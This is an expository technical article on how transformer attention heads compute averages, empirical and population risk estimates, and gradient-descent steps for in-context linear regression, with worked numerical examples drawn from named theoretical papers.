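# Attention heads as averagers: how transformers estimate losses and risks from examples in the prompt

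## What are attention, in-context learning and empirical risk?

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of vectors and outputs another sequence of the same length. Nearly all large language models are transformers. Their distinctive component is the attention head, which takes a weighted average of vectors from different positions in the sequence. Averaging is also the basic tool of statistics, so when the sequence contains labelled examples of a task, known as demonstrations, a head can in principle compute the mean label, the mean error of a candidate predictor, or the direction in which to change that predictor to reduce its error. Since 2022, researchers have studied whether transformers actually learn from their prompts in this way.

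### Tokens, layers and heads

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. A text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model replaces each token with a vector of numbers and usually adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between tokens, followed by a small feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Both parts add their output to the existing vector, so later layers can still use earlier results. The encoder in the original model had six layers with eight heads each.

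The arithmetic inside one head is short, and Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, set it out as pseudocode. The head multiplies the vector $e_i$ of each token by three learned matrices (there are also constant terms, which most theoretical work drops):

$$q_i = W_q e_i, \qquad k_i = W_k e_i, \qquad v_i = W_v e_i.$$

An attention head computes a query vector $q_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$ for each token $i$. The inner product $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j$ is the score of token $j$ for token $i$. The head turns the scores into attention weights, multiplies each value vector by its weight, and adds up the results. Most language models mask later positions, so a token's average covers only itself and the tokens before it.

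The table lists three ways of turning scores into weights that matter for what follows. Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors and $N$ is the number of demonstrations. The third column gives the weights for a toy case of three tokens with scores 2, 0 and −1, where $N = 3$ and $d_k = 1$.

| Attention | Output for token $i$ | Weights in the toy case | Do the weights sum to 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
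| Softmax | $\sum_j \dfrac{\exp(s_{ij}/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_r \exp(s_{ir}/\sqrt{d_k})}\, v_j$ | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 | Always |
| Linear | $\dfrac{1}{N}\sum_j s_{ij}\, v_j$ | 2/3, 0, −1/3 | Not in general, and they can be negative |
| Normalised ReLU | $\dfrac{1}{N}\sum_j \max(s_{ij}, 0)\, v_j$ | 2/3, 0, 0 | Not in general, but they are never negative |

Softmax attention is the standard kind. Its weights are non-negative and sum to one over the positions that the token can access (*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, 2026), so its output is a weighted average. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ only keeps the scale of the scores steady, because the inner product of the query and key vectors has variance $d_k$ if their components are independent with mean 0 and variance 1.

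Theorists mostly prefer the other two, because the exponential makes softmax awkward to analyse. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) removes the softmax and uses the raw scores as weights. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) does the same and divides by $N$. The result is a weighted sum, not an average. Doubling every score doubles the output of linear attention, whereas in softmax attention it only shifts more weight towards the highest-scoring tokens.

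Normalised ReLU attention comes from *Transformers as Statisticians* by Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023). They note that its weights typically add up to a moderate constant, and they regard replacing softmax with ReLU as a technical convenience that changes nothing essential. They also cite other researchers' experiments in which ReLU transformers did as well as softmax ones on many language tasks. Those results give some reassurance about performance, but they don't show that the two kinds of transformer do the same thing internally.

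### Learning from a prompt, and what risk means

In-context learning is adaptation to a task from demonstrations in the prompt, with the model's weights unchanged. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, illustrate it with a prompt that pairs "maison" with "house" and "chat" with "cat" and then stops after "chien". A language model that continues with "dog" has used the two pairs to settle what it should do with the third word. Each pair is a demonstration $(x, y)$, an input with its label. The final input, whose label the model must supply, is the query. (It has nothing to do with the query vector, which every token has.)

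Now take some predictor $f$, that is, any rule that maps an input to a guess at its label. A loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ measures how bad the guess is, and the usual choice for numerical labels is the squared error $(f(x) - y)^2$. Two averages of the loss need separate names:

$$\hat{L}_N(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(f(x_i), y_i), \qquad L(f) = \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f(x), y)].$$

The empirical risk $\hat{L}_N$ is the average loss over the $N$ demonstrations, which we can compute from the prompt. The population risk $L$ is the expected loss on a new example from the same source. It is the risk that matters for the query, but we can only estimate it from the prompt.

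Suppose the demonstrations are drawn independently from the same source as the query, and $f$ was chosen without using them. Then each loss is a random number with mean $L(f)$, the population risk. The empirical risk averages $N$ of these losses, so it has the same mean and a variance $N$ times smaller. If individual losses have a standard deviation of 1, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.2 with 25 demonstrations and by about 0.1 with 100.

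The condition on $f$ matters because the empirical risk of a predictor fitted to the demonstrations tends to understate its risk on new inputs. For example, least squares fits a linear rule by minimizing the empirical risk under squared loss. Given 20 noisy demonstrations with 20-dimensional inputs, it will normally fit all of them exactly. Its empirical risk is then zero, although its predictions for new inputs can be poor.

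To produce a transformer that learns in context, researchers train it on many prompts, adjusting its weights to lower its mean error on the queries. This mean is taken over prompts during training, whereas the empirical risk is a mean over the demonstrations inside one prompt, after the weights have stopped changing. Von Oswald and colleagues describe this arrangement as learning on two time scales. On the fast time scale, the research question is whether the forward pass (the single run of the prompt through the layers) lowers an empirical risk.

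### The standard experiment

Most research on this question uses synthetic linear regression instead of natural language, because nobody can write down the population risk of a translation rule. For every prompt, the experimenter draws a new random vector $w$, usually from a Gaussian distribution, and then draws inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and a query input. The labels are $y_i = w \cdot x_i$, with random noise added in some versions. The transformer receives the $N$ pairs and the query input, but not $w$, and must output a number close to $w \cdot x_{\text{query}}$. Because $w$ changes from prompt to prompt, the transformer's fixed weights cannot store it, and any information about a prompt's particular $w$ must come from the demonstrations.

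Zhang and colleagues lay out the prompt as a matrix with one token per column. The label of each demonstration sits beneath its input, and a zero stands where the query's label is missing:

$$E = \begin{pmatrix} x_1 & x_2 & \cdots & x_N & x_{\text{query}} \\ y_1 & y_2 & \cdots & y_N & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With two-dimensional inputs and $w = (1, -2)$, for instance, the columns might be $(1, 0, 1)$, $(0, 1, -2)$ and $(3, 1, 0)$. The last entry of the last column, where the experimenter reads the prediction, should end up as $3 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot (-2) = 1$. Bai and colleagues add rows at the bottom: zeros for working space, a constant 1, and a flag that separates demonstrations from the query.

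The matrix has $N + 1$ columns, and papers differ in how the head treats the last one, which holds the query. Von Oswald and colleagues leave it out of the sum in their hand-built layer. Zhang and colleagues include it but still divide by $N$, while the general definition in Bai and colleagues divides by the length of the whole sequence. These differences hardly matter when there are many demonstrations.

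A more substantial difference is that Garg and colleagues alternate between a token for $x_i$ and a token for $y_i$ instead of stacking the two. The tokens are padded with zeros to the same length, and the format is closer to how a language model receives text. A head can then combine an input with its label only after an earlier layer has brought the two together. Von Oswald and colleagues found evidence that trained transformers use their early layers to put the tokens into a suitable form.

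### What Garg and colleagues found

The experiment that started this line of work used inputs of 20 dimensions and no noise. Garg and colleagues trained a softmax transformer with 12 layers, 8 heads per layer and 9.5 million parameters, which is small for a language model. They trained it without any text, for 500,000 steps with 64 new prompts in each, which makes 32 million different vectors $w$. They measured the squared error on new prompts and divided it by 20, so that a model that always answers 0 would score about 1.

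The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 demonstrations and 0.0006 after 40. Least squares, the best possible method here, has an error of exactly 0 from 20 demonstrations on, because 20 noise-free equations determine 20 unknowns. When there are too few demonstrations to determine $w$, the best guess uses only the part of $w$ that lies in the directions the inputs cover. The transformer's predictions varied with the query almost exactly as this best guess does.

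Memorisation of the training tasks is not a plausible explanation for the transformer's accuracy. Garg and colleagues calculated that a model that had stored all 32 million training vectors, and always picked the one nearest to the true $w$, would still have an error of about 0.2. They also trained a transformer on only 10,000 distinct vectors. It did nearly as well as the original, although picking the best of those 10,000 would give an error of about 0.5.

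They also ruled out a simple kind of averaging, which estimates $w$ by the mean $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$. This mean needs no matrix inversion and is an obvious thing for an attention head to compute. It is also, up to a constant factor, the result of one step of gradient descent from zero. For Gaussian inputs in $d$ dimensions, its expected error is $(d+1)/N$ on the same scale, or about 0.5 after 40 demonstrations. The transformer's error was almost a thousand times smaller. If the transformer works by averaging, it must average repeatedly or average something more elaborate than $y_i x_i$.

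### Why accuracy does not reveal the procedure

Even if a transformer's predictions match those of least squares, it could be computing them in several ways. Write $X$ for the matrix whose rows are the inputs and $y$ for the list of labels. One can compute the least squares solution $(X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top y$ directly by inverting $X^\top X$. One can also start from a rough solution and correct it for one demonstration at a time, take many small steps of gradient descent, or use Newton's method, which needs far fewer steps. With enough noise-free demonstrations, only one $w$ fits the data and every sound procedure will find it, so the final prediction can't show which procedure the transformer uses.

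In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) prove that a transformer can carry out either a step of gradient descent or the one-demonstration-at-a-time correction. Their main measure of similarity between two methods is the mean squared difference between the methods' predictions, which can't distinguish algorithms that produce the same output. They therefore also test trained transformers on prompts that don't determine the answer, where different methods give different predictions, and look for traces of intermediate results in the layers.

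Even evidence of that sort tends to narrow down which algorithm a transformer runs without identifying it exactly. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) concludes that trained transformers resemble Newton's method more than gradient descent, but explicitly does not claim that they run Newton's method itself.

### Can, does after training, does in practice

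Three claims run through this literature, and it is worth keeping them apart because each needs its own evidence.

One claim is that a transformer can compute a given thing. Researchers prove this by construction, choosing the weights by hand and checking that the output is right. Such a proof also shows how many layers and heads are enough. It doesn't show whether any real model has weights like that, and Akyürek and colleagues warn that trained models "might implement other learning algorithms".

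Another claim is that training finds the solution. Zhang and colleagues observe that the early constructions did not settle whether it does, and von Oswald and colleagues discuss the two claims in separate sections, one on what linear attention "can" emulate and one on what trained transformers "do". The result of Garg and colleagues supports this claim only in part, because it shows that ordinary training produces an accurate in-context learner but does not identify the mechanism.

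The strongest claim is that deployed language models do the same when given demonstrations in a prompt. These models were trained on text, not on millions of regression problems in a fixed format. Garg and colleagues called the extent of such learning in large language models "still open". Four years later, *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language model theory, still describes the mechanism as an open question. It sorts the explanations into an algorithmic camp, which holds that models execute learning procedures on the demonstrations, and a representation camp, which holds that demonstrations help a model locate a task it already learned in training. If the representation camp is right, a language model can answer the query without estimating any risk.

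## How does an attention head compute an average, and with it a loss?

A transformer with hand-picked weights can estimate risks, whether or not language models do, and we can show this with little more than the attention formula. We start with the plain mean because every loss estimate below is one.

### Equal scores give the plain mean

If every entry of the matrix $W_q$ is zero, then every query vector is zero and so is every score. Softmax then gives each of the $n$ value vectors a weight of $1/n$, so the head outputs their mean. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, get the same result by making the query and key vectors constant across positions, and they call this averaging uniform attention. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025) include it in *The Transformer Cookbook* as one of the standard softmax recipes for writing algorithms directly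 into a transformer's weights.

Suppose a prompt has three demonstrations, $(1, 2)$, $(2, 5)$ and $(3, 5)$, each an input followed by its label. If the value matrix picks out the label, the head outputs $(2 + 5 + 5)/3 = 4$. With a causal mask, the same head outputs the running means 2, 3.5 and 4 at the three positions.

The query's label slot holds a zero, so a uniform head that covers all four tokens includes that zero in the average and computes $(2 + 5 + 5 + 0)/4 = 3$. The sum is right, but the divisor is 4 instead of 3. If the number of demonstrations never changes, multiplying the value matrix by 4/3 corrects this.

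A mean label is a crude summary of a task. But a uniform head can average anything that the tokens hold, including whatever an earlier feed-forward layer has written there. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) rests its theory on a transformer of exactly this kind:

$$M(P) = \rho\!\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \phi(x_i, y_i),\; x_{k+1}\right).$$

A network $\phi$ turns each of $k$ demonstrations into a feature vector, a head with zero query and key matrices averages those vectors, and a network $\rho$ combines the mean with the query input. Given the task, the demonstrations are independent draws from the same distribution, so the average can ignore their order without losing information. If the features are the losses of a few fixed predictors, the mean vector contains their empirical risks.

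### Averages over part of the prompt

Often the useful mean covers only some of the tokens, such as the demonstrations without the query. Give every token an extra coordinate $t$, equal to 1 for the tokens that should count and 0 for the rest. In normalised ReLU attention, a constant query vector and a key equal to $t$ make the score equal to $t$, so an unmarked token gets a weight of exactly zero. With $n$ marked tokens out of $N$, the head outputs

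$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} t_j\, y_j = \frac{n}{N} \times (\text{mean label of the marked tokens}).$$

If the first two demonstrations in the example are marked, the head adds their labels and divides the sum by three, so it outputs $7/3$ rather than their mean, 3.5.

Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, encounter the same factor when building softmax transformers that count symbols. At position $i$, their uniform head gives the count divided by $i + 1$ (the extra 1 is for a start marker), because "attention computes an average rather than a sum". When $n$ and $N$ are fixed, scaling the value matrix by $N/n$ corrects for this, as Bai and colleagues do. When they vary, another head can compute $n/N$ by averaging $t$, but a ReLU feed-forward layer can't easily divide by the result because it computes only piecewise-linear functions. The factor is harmless for some purposes,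 such as finding the larger of two averages over the same subset, because it scales both equally.

Softmax weights, by contrast, always sum to 1, so no factor appears, but the unmarked tokens always keep some weight. If the two marked demonstrations have a score of 10 and the third has 0, the output is 3.50003 instead of 3.5. This difference is negligible for most purposes.

### A candidate predictor in the query vector

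To get from labels to losses, the head needs a predictor to evaluate. Let the candidate be $f(x) = wx$, and let the token that computes the loss hold the slope $w$ in its working space. Choose the matrices so that this token's query vector is $(w, -1)$ and the key of demonstration $j$ is $(x_j, y_j)$. The score is then

$$(w, -1) \cdot (x_j, y_j) = w x_j - y_j,$$

which is the residual, the prediction minus the label. The score is a good place to compute it because an inner product multiplies two variable numbers exactly. Feed-forward layers can't: the recipe for $xy$ in Yang and colleagues is only approximate.

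A normalised ReLU head whose value is always 1 now outputs $\frac{1}{N}\sum_j \max(w x_j - y_j, 0)$, the average amount by which the candidate predicts too high. A second head with the query vector $(-w, 1)$ gives the average amount by which it predicts too low. Since $|r| = \max(r, 0) + \max(-r, 0)$, the two outputs add up to exactly the mean absolute error, which is the empirical risk of $f$ under the absolute loss.

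At $w = 2$, the predictions for the three demonstrations are 2, 4 and 6, and the labels are 2, 5 and 5. Each head outputs 1/3, and the mean absolute error is 2/3. The table also shows two other slopes, and the mean squared error for comparison.

| Slope $w$ | Residuals | Too-high head | Too-low head | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.5, −2, −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
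| 2 | 0, −1, 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 2.5 | 0.5, 0, 2.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.17 |

The heads' matrices are the same in all three rows. Only the number $w$ in the token differs, so a transformer can evaluate a slope that it computed from the same prompt in the previous layer.

The query token must also be kept out of the average. Suppose its input is 4 and its label slot is zero. Its score at $w = 2$ is then 8, and the too-high head outputs $(0 + 0 + 1 + 8)/4 = 2.25$. Bai and colleagues exclude unwanted tokens by subtracting a penalty inside the score. They flag each token with $t_j = -1$ if its loss should count, $0$ if it is the query, and $1$ if it is a demonstration reserved for fitting the predictor. The penalty is $2R(1 + t_j)$, where $R$ is a bound on the size of the predictions and labels, so it is 0 for the tokens that count and at least $2R$ for the others. This pushes any unwanted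 score to zero or below, and the ReLU then outputs zero. In the example, the too-high head now gives 1/4, and the factor 4/3 brings it back to 1/3.

### Squared error

To square a residual, a head needs it twice, once in the score and once in the value. The difficulty is that a value vector comes from the demonstration's own token, and that token does not contain the candidate $w$ unless an earlier layer has put it there. So assume that each token already holds its residual $r_j$. One linear attention head with a constant query vector, key $r_j$ and value $r_j$ then outputs

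$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j \cdot r_j,$$

the mean squared error. At $w = 2$ this is again 2/3, but only because every residual happens to be 0, 1 or −1. Normalised ReLU attention needs two heads for the same job, one with value $r_j$ and one with value $-r_j$, since $\max(r, 0)\,r + \max(-r, 0)(-r) = r^2$.

Standard softmax attention can also be used to compute some losses exactly if a feed-forward layer does the nonlinear part. Yang and colleagues show that feed-forward ReLU layers can exactly compute any continuous piecewise-linear function with finitely many pieces. The absolute value is such a function, so a feed-forward layer can replace each stored residual with its absolute value, and a softmax head with uniform weights can average the results. Computing the mean absolute error exactly therefore doesn't depend on the theorists' choice of attention. This method only approximates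 the squared error.

### Other losses as sums of ReLUs

Many useful losses are smooth curves. The logistic loss for yes-or-no labels is one, and no finite number of ReLUs reproduces it exactly. Bai and colleagues therefore define a class of functions that ReLU heads can imitate. A function $g$ of $k$ variables is $(\varepsilon, R, M, C)$-approximable by a sum of ReLUs if some function of the form

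$$h(z) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} c_m \max(a_m \cdot [z; 1],\, 0), \qquad \sum_{m=1}^{M} |c_m| \le C, \qquad \|a_m\|_1 \le 1,$$

differs from $g$ by at most $\varepsilon$ wherever all coordinates of $z$ lie between $-R$ and $R$. Here $[z; 1]$ is the vector $z$ with a 1 appended, and $\|a_m\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $a_m$. For a loss, $z$ consists of a prediction and a label. The absolute error fits the definition with $M = 2$, $C = 4$ and $\varepsilon = 0$.

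Each head handles one term of the sum. For head $m$, the query vector contains $a_m$, the key contains the stored prediction $f(x_j)$, the label $y_j$ and a 1, and the value contains $c_m$. Together, the $M$ heads output the mean of $h(f(x_j), y_j)$ over the demonstrations. If $h$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the loss at every demonstration, its mean is within $\varepsilon$ of the empirical risk. The construction for choosing among predictors uses $MK$ heads in a single layer to evaluate $K$ predictors at once.

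How large must $M$ be? For any loss with three continuous derivatives, Bai and colleagues prove that a number of heads proportional to

$$\frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

is enough for small $\varepsilon$, with a constant that depends on how smooth the loss is. Cutting the error tenfold thus costs more than a hundred times as many heads. The proof is itself an argument about sampling. It writes the loss as a weighted average over infinitely many ReLUs, draws $M$ of them at random, and uses the fact that a mean of $M$ random draws typically misses its target by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{M}$. The logarithm pays for accuracy at all inputs simultaneously. Since a random draw succeeds with positive probability, a good set of heads must exist, although the argument does not identify one.

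This is an upper bound for a very broad class of functions, and particular losses can need far fewer ReLU terms. For residuals between −1 and 1, eleven ReLU terms can produce ten straight pieces of equal width that approximate $r^2$ to within 0.01. At that accuracy, the factor $1/\varepsilon^2$ in the bound is already 10,000. So the bound is a poor guide to how many heads a real model would need for a simple loss.

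The same device can average functions of the labels alone. Bai and colleagues build a test that checks whether every label in a prompt is 0 or 1, so that the transformer can choose between regression and classification. The test averages a function $\psi(y)$ with two narrow triangular peaks of height 1, one at 0 and one at 1. A triangular peak is a sum of three ReLUs, so six heads compute the test exactly. The average is 1 for binary labels and, because the peaks are narrow, 0 for the labels 2, 5 and 5.

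### Approximation error and sampling error

A head that computes the empirical risk perfectly has still only estimated the population risk. Write $\tilde{L}$ for what the heads output, $\hat{L}_N$ for the empirical risk and $L$ for the population risk. Then

$$|\tilde{L}(f) - L(f)| \;\le\; \underbrace{|\tilde{L}(f) - \hat{L}_N(f)|}_{\text{approximation error}} \;+\; \underbrace{|\hat{L}_N(f) - L(f)|}_{\text{sampling error}}.$$

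The architecture introduces an approximation error of at most $\varepsilon$, which more demonstrations do not reduce. Adding heads does not reduce the sampling error, because that error comes from the prompt.

When the demonstrations are independent and the predictor was chosen without them, the usual measure of sampling error is the standard error $s/\sqrt{N}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the individual losses. In the running example, the absolute losses at $w = 2$ are 0, 1 and 1. Their sample standard deviation is 0.58, so the estimate of 0.67 has a standard error of 0.33. With only three demonstrations, the estimate of the risk is very rough, even if the heads compute the average precisely.

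Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee that does not require $s$. If every loss lies between 0 and $B$, then

$$\Pr\big(|\hat{L}_N(f) - L(f)| \ge u\big) \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2Nu^2}{B^2}\right).$$

For losses between 0 and 1, the inequality guarantees with 95% probability that the error is below 0.30 with 20 demonstrations and below 0.030 with 2,000. These bounds are loose when the losses vary little. If $s = 0.25$, the standard errors are 0.056 and 0.0056, and an error twice that size would be unusual.

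Suppose the heads approximate the loss with $\varepsilon = 0.05$. With 20 demonstrations this hardly matters, because sampling error is at least as large. With 2,000 it can be most of the total error, and further demonstrations would be wasted. Shrinking $\varepsilon$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ takes on the order of $N \log N$ heads by the general bound. This large number is one reason to read such constructions as proofs that a transformer can estimate the loss, not as practical designs. Bai and colleagues' result for logistic regression and related models does permit the number of heads to grow roughly in proportion to $N$.

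### The prompt as a distribution

There is a tidier way to describe all these averages. Place a probability of $1/N$ on each demonstration and call the result the empirical distribution of the prompt,

$$\hat{\mu}_N = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \delta_{z_i}, \qquad z_i = (x_i, y_i),$$

where $\delta_{z_i}$ stands for a unit of probability located at $z_i$. A mean over the demonstrations is then an expectation under $\hat{\mu}_N$. Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré (2024), in *Transformers are Universal In-context Learners*, write the whole softmax head in these terms. For a distribution $\mu$ and a token $z$ with query vector $q(z)$, the output is a ratio of two expectations:

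$$A(\mu, z) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mu}\big[\exp(q(z) \cdot k(u)/\sqrt{d_k})\; v(u)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mu}\big[\exp(q(z) \cdot k(u)/\sqrt{d_k})\big]}.$$

When $\mu = \hat{\mu}_N$, this formula is ordinary softmax attention over the demonstrations. If all the scores are zero and $v(u)$ is a loss, its output is the empirical risk. Replacing $\hat{\mu}_N$ with the distribution that generated the demonstrations then gives the population risk, which differs from the empirical risk by the sampling error.

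The formula also shows that an average omits the number of demonstrations, $N$. Writing every demonstration twice leaves $\hat{\mu}_N$, and therefore the output, unchanged. A mean loss of 2/3 can come from three demonstrations or three thousand, although its standard error is about thirty times smaller with three thousand. To recover $N$, a transformer needs a token that occurs only once, such as the query. If a head attends uniformly to the demonstrations and the query, and averages a flag that is 1 on the query and 0 elsewhere, it outputs $1/(N+1)$.

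Furuya and colleagues use this description to prove an approximation theorem for tokens that stay in a bounded region. For any continuous function of the distribution and the current token, and any chosen accuracy, there is one transformer with fixed weights that approximates the function to that accuracy for every number of tokens, including in the limit of infinitely many. The mean of a continuous loss is such a function. Unlike in the single-layer construction of Bai and colleagues, the number of heads per layer need not grow with the accuracy. But the theorem gives no explicit bound on the number of layers or the size of the feed-forward networks, so it does not show that the deeper transformer is smaller overall. For causal attention, Furuya and colleagues assign each token a time and take expectations only over tokens at the same time or earlier.

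Later papers ask how fast the output for a finite prompt approaches its limit. Boursier and Boyer (2025), in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, bound the mean squared difference by

$$c_1 \sigma^6\, \frac{\ln N}{N^{c_2/\sigma^2}},$$

where $\sigma \ge 1$ measures the spread of the tokens, and the constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the head's matrices and the dimension. For a uniform head the corresponding quantity is simply the variance of a mean, which shrinks as $1/N$. The guarantee for a general softmax head can be much slower because its weights are exponentials of the scores, and a single token with a very high score can dominate the average. What unequal weights do to the estimate is a subject of its own.

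Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, use empirical distributions to compare two kinds of training. A causal model, such as GPT, predicts each label from the demonstrations before it, while a masked model, such as BERT, uses all the other demonstrations. In the running example, a causal predictor that answers with the mean label would give 2 for the second demonstration and 3.5 for the third. A masked one would give 5, 3.5 and 3.5 for the three demonstrations. Neither average includes the label being predicted, so the training loss is not artificially lowered by testing a predictor on its own data. Liu and colleagues prove upper bounds of the same order on how much worse each kind of model does than the best predictor in its class. In their experiments on learning simple functions, a masked transformer did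 about as well as a causal one in the style of GPT-2.

### How many bits an average needs

The arithmetic so far has been exact, but computers store numbers with a limited number of bits, so every floating-point format has a smallest positive number. A uniform head over $n$ tokens gives each token a weight of $1/n$. If $1/n$ is less than half that smallest number, it rounds to zero. Every weight is then zero, and the head outputs the zero vector.

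Merrill and Sabharwal prove this formally. With $p$ bits, at most $2^{2^p}$ tokens can have a nonzero weight. Prompts can be longer than that for any fixed $p$, so a transformer with fixed precision cannot implement uniform attention at every length. Theorists avoid this limit by letting the precision grow with the prompt length $n$. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), describes a number of bits proportional to $\log n$ as the common assumption. This is a mild requirement, since $\log_2 n$ is only about 20 for a million tokens.

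The double exponential makes the limit large for 16-bit formats. For float16, Merrill and Sabharwal calculate a maximum of $2^{26}$ tokens, or about 67 million. For bfloat16, which uses more of its 16 bits for the exponent, the maximum is $2^{134}$, or about $10^{40}$ (the paper prints $10^{42}$, apparently in error). Prompts now reach millions of tokens, according to Yang and colleagues, which is within both limits. But the limit for an 8-bit format is around 2,048 tokens, and many ordinary prompts are longer. A system that stored its attention weights in 8 bits could therefore be unable to compute a uniform average over those prompts.

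A transformer can also compute an average well enough but fail to make exact decisions from it. *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (Zhu and Chiang, 2026) studies majority voting, where a one-layer transformer must decide whether more than half of $n$ symbols are 1s. The two closest cases differ by a single symbol, so their averages differ by only $1/n$, and the decision threshold must fall within that gap. The share of weight settings that get every input right shrinks in proportion to $1/(n \log n)$. The paper's models, trained on up to 51 symbols, averaged 82.6% accuracy at ten times that length.

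Estimating a risk requires less precise arithmetic. Let the loss be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and suppose that a predictor is wrong half the time. With 2,000 demonstrations, one more mistake changes the empirical risk by 0.0005, but the standard error is 0.011, about 22 times as much. Miscounting by a few mistakes therefore adds little to the error already due to sampling.

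## How does averaging become a step of gradient descent?

The mean loss measures how well a given predictor performs. Improving the predictor also requires knowing which direction to change it in. Under squared loss, that direction is also a sample mean, so a single attention head can compute it.

### The gradient is a sample mean

Take a linear predictor $f(x) = w \cdot x$ and half its mean squared error over the demonstrations:

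$$\hat{L}_N(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2.$$

A small change in one coordinate of $w$ changes the $i$-th prediction in proportion to the same coordinate of $x_i$. The chain rule therefore gives

$$\nabla \hat{L}_N(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (w \cdot x_i - y_i)\, x_i,$$

the average over the demonstrations of residual times input. (The half in the loss cancels the 2 that comes from squaring.) Gradient descent moves $w$ a short way against the gradient, from $w$ to $w - \eta \nabla \hat{L}_N(w)$, where $\eta$ is the step size.

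For the demonstrations $(1, 2)$, $(2, 5)$ and $(3, 5)$ from the previous section, every prediction at $w = 0$ is 0, so the residuals are −2, −5 and −5. Multiplying each residual by its input gives −2, −10 and −15, which average −9. A step of size 0.2 moves the slope to $0 + 0.2 \times 9 = 1.8$, so the prediction for a query with input 4 becomes 7.2. The least squares slope is $27/14$, or about 1.93, so this one step covers about 93% of the distance from 0 to that slope.

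A linear attention head can produce the 7.2 without ever forming the slope. Starting from zero, the new weight vector is $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$, so its prediction for a query input $x_{\text{query}}$ is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (x_{\text{query}} \cdot x_i)\,(\eta\, y_i).$$

This is the formula for linear attention with $x_{\text{query}}$ as the query vector, $x_i$ as the keys and $\eta y_i$ as the values. In the example, the scores are 4, 8 and 12, and the values are 0.4, 1 and 1. The products are 1.6, 8 and 12, and their mean is 7.2.

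One step of gradient descent from zero gives the simple average, which is far too inaccurate to explain the results of Garg and colleagues. Gradient descent can explain them only if the layers repeat the step and each layer passes its result to the next in a usable form. There are two well-known ways to do this.

### Updating the labels instead of the weights

Von Oswald and colleagues store no weight vector at all. Their construction rests on a small identity. If a gradient step changes $w_0$ by $\Delta w$, the new residual on demonstration $j$ is

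$$(w_0 + \Delta w) \cdot x_j - y_j \;=\; w_0 \cdot x_j - (y_j - \Delta w \cdot x_j).$$

The right-hand side is the residual of the old weights on a changed label. Changing the weights therefore has the same effect on the loss as shifting the labels in the opposite direction. An attention head can easily shift the labels because each token contains its own label.

For tokens $(x_j, y_j)$ with a single numerical label, the matrices are

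$$W_q = W_k = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_v = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ w_0^\top & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N} I.$$

The query and key matrices keep the input and delete the label, so the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is $x_i \cdot x_j$. The value matrix puts the residual $w_0 \cdot x_i - y_i$ in the label slot and zeros elsewhere. The matrix $P$ multiplies the output of the head. It supplies both the step size and the division by $N$, which their version of linear attention leaves out. The head therefore adds

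$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (w_0 \cdot x_i - y_i)\,(x_i \cdot x_j) \;=\; -\Delta w \cdot x_j$$

to the label slot of token $j$, which is the change that the identity calls for.

The query has no label, so its label slot starts at $-w_0 \cdot x_{\text{query}}$. The slot gets the same update as the others and ends at minus the new prediction, which a final multiplication by −1 turns into the answer. Because the updated labels already include the change in the weights, a second layer with the same matrices takes a second step. With $w_0 = 0$ and $\eta = 0.2$, the label slots in the example change as follows.

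| Token | Input | Label slot at the start | After one layer | After two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Demonstration 2 | 2 | 5 | 1.4 | 1.16 |
| Demonstration 3 | 3 | 5 | −0.4 | −0.76 |
| Query | 4 | 0 | −7.2 | −7.68 |

Each demonstration's slot now holds its label minus the current prediction. The query's slot gives predictions of 7.2 and 7.68, corresponding to slopes of 1.8 and 1.92.

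The sum must run over the demonstrations only. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that including the query is harmless when $w_0$ is zero. That is right in the first layer, where the query's value is also zero. But in the second layer of this example, the query's slot holds −7.2 and its score with itself is 16, so including it would add $\frac{0.2}{3} \times 16 \times 7.2 = 7.68$ to that slot and wipe out the prediction.

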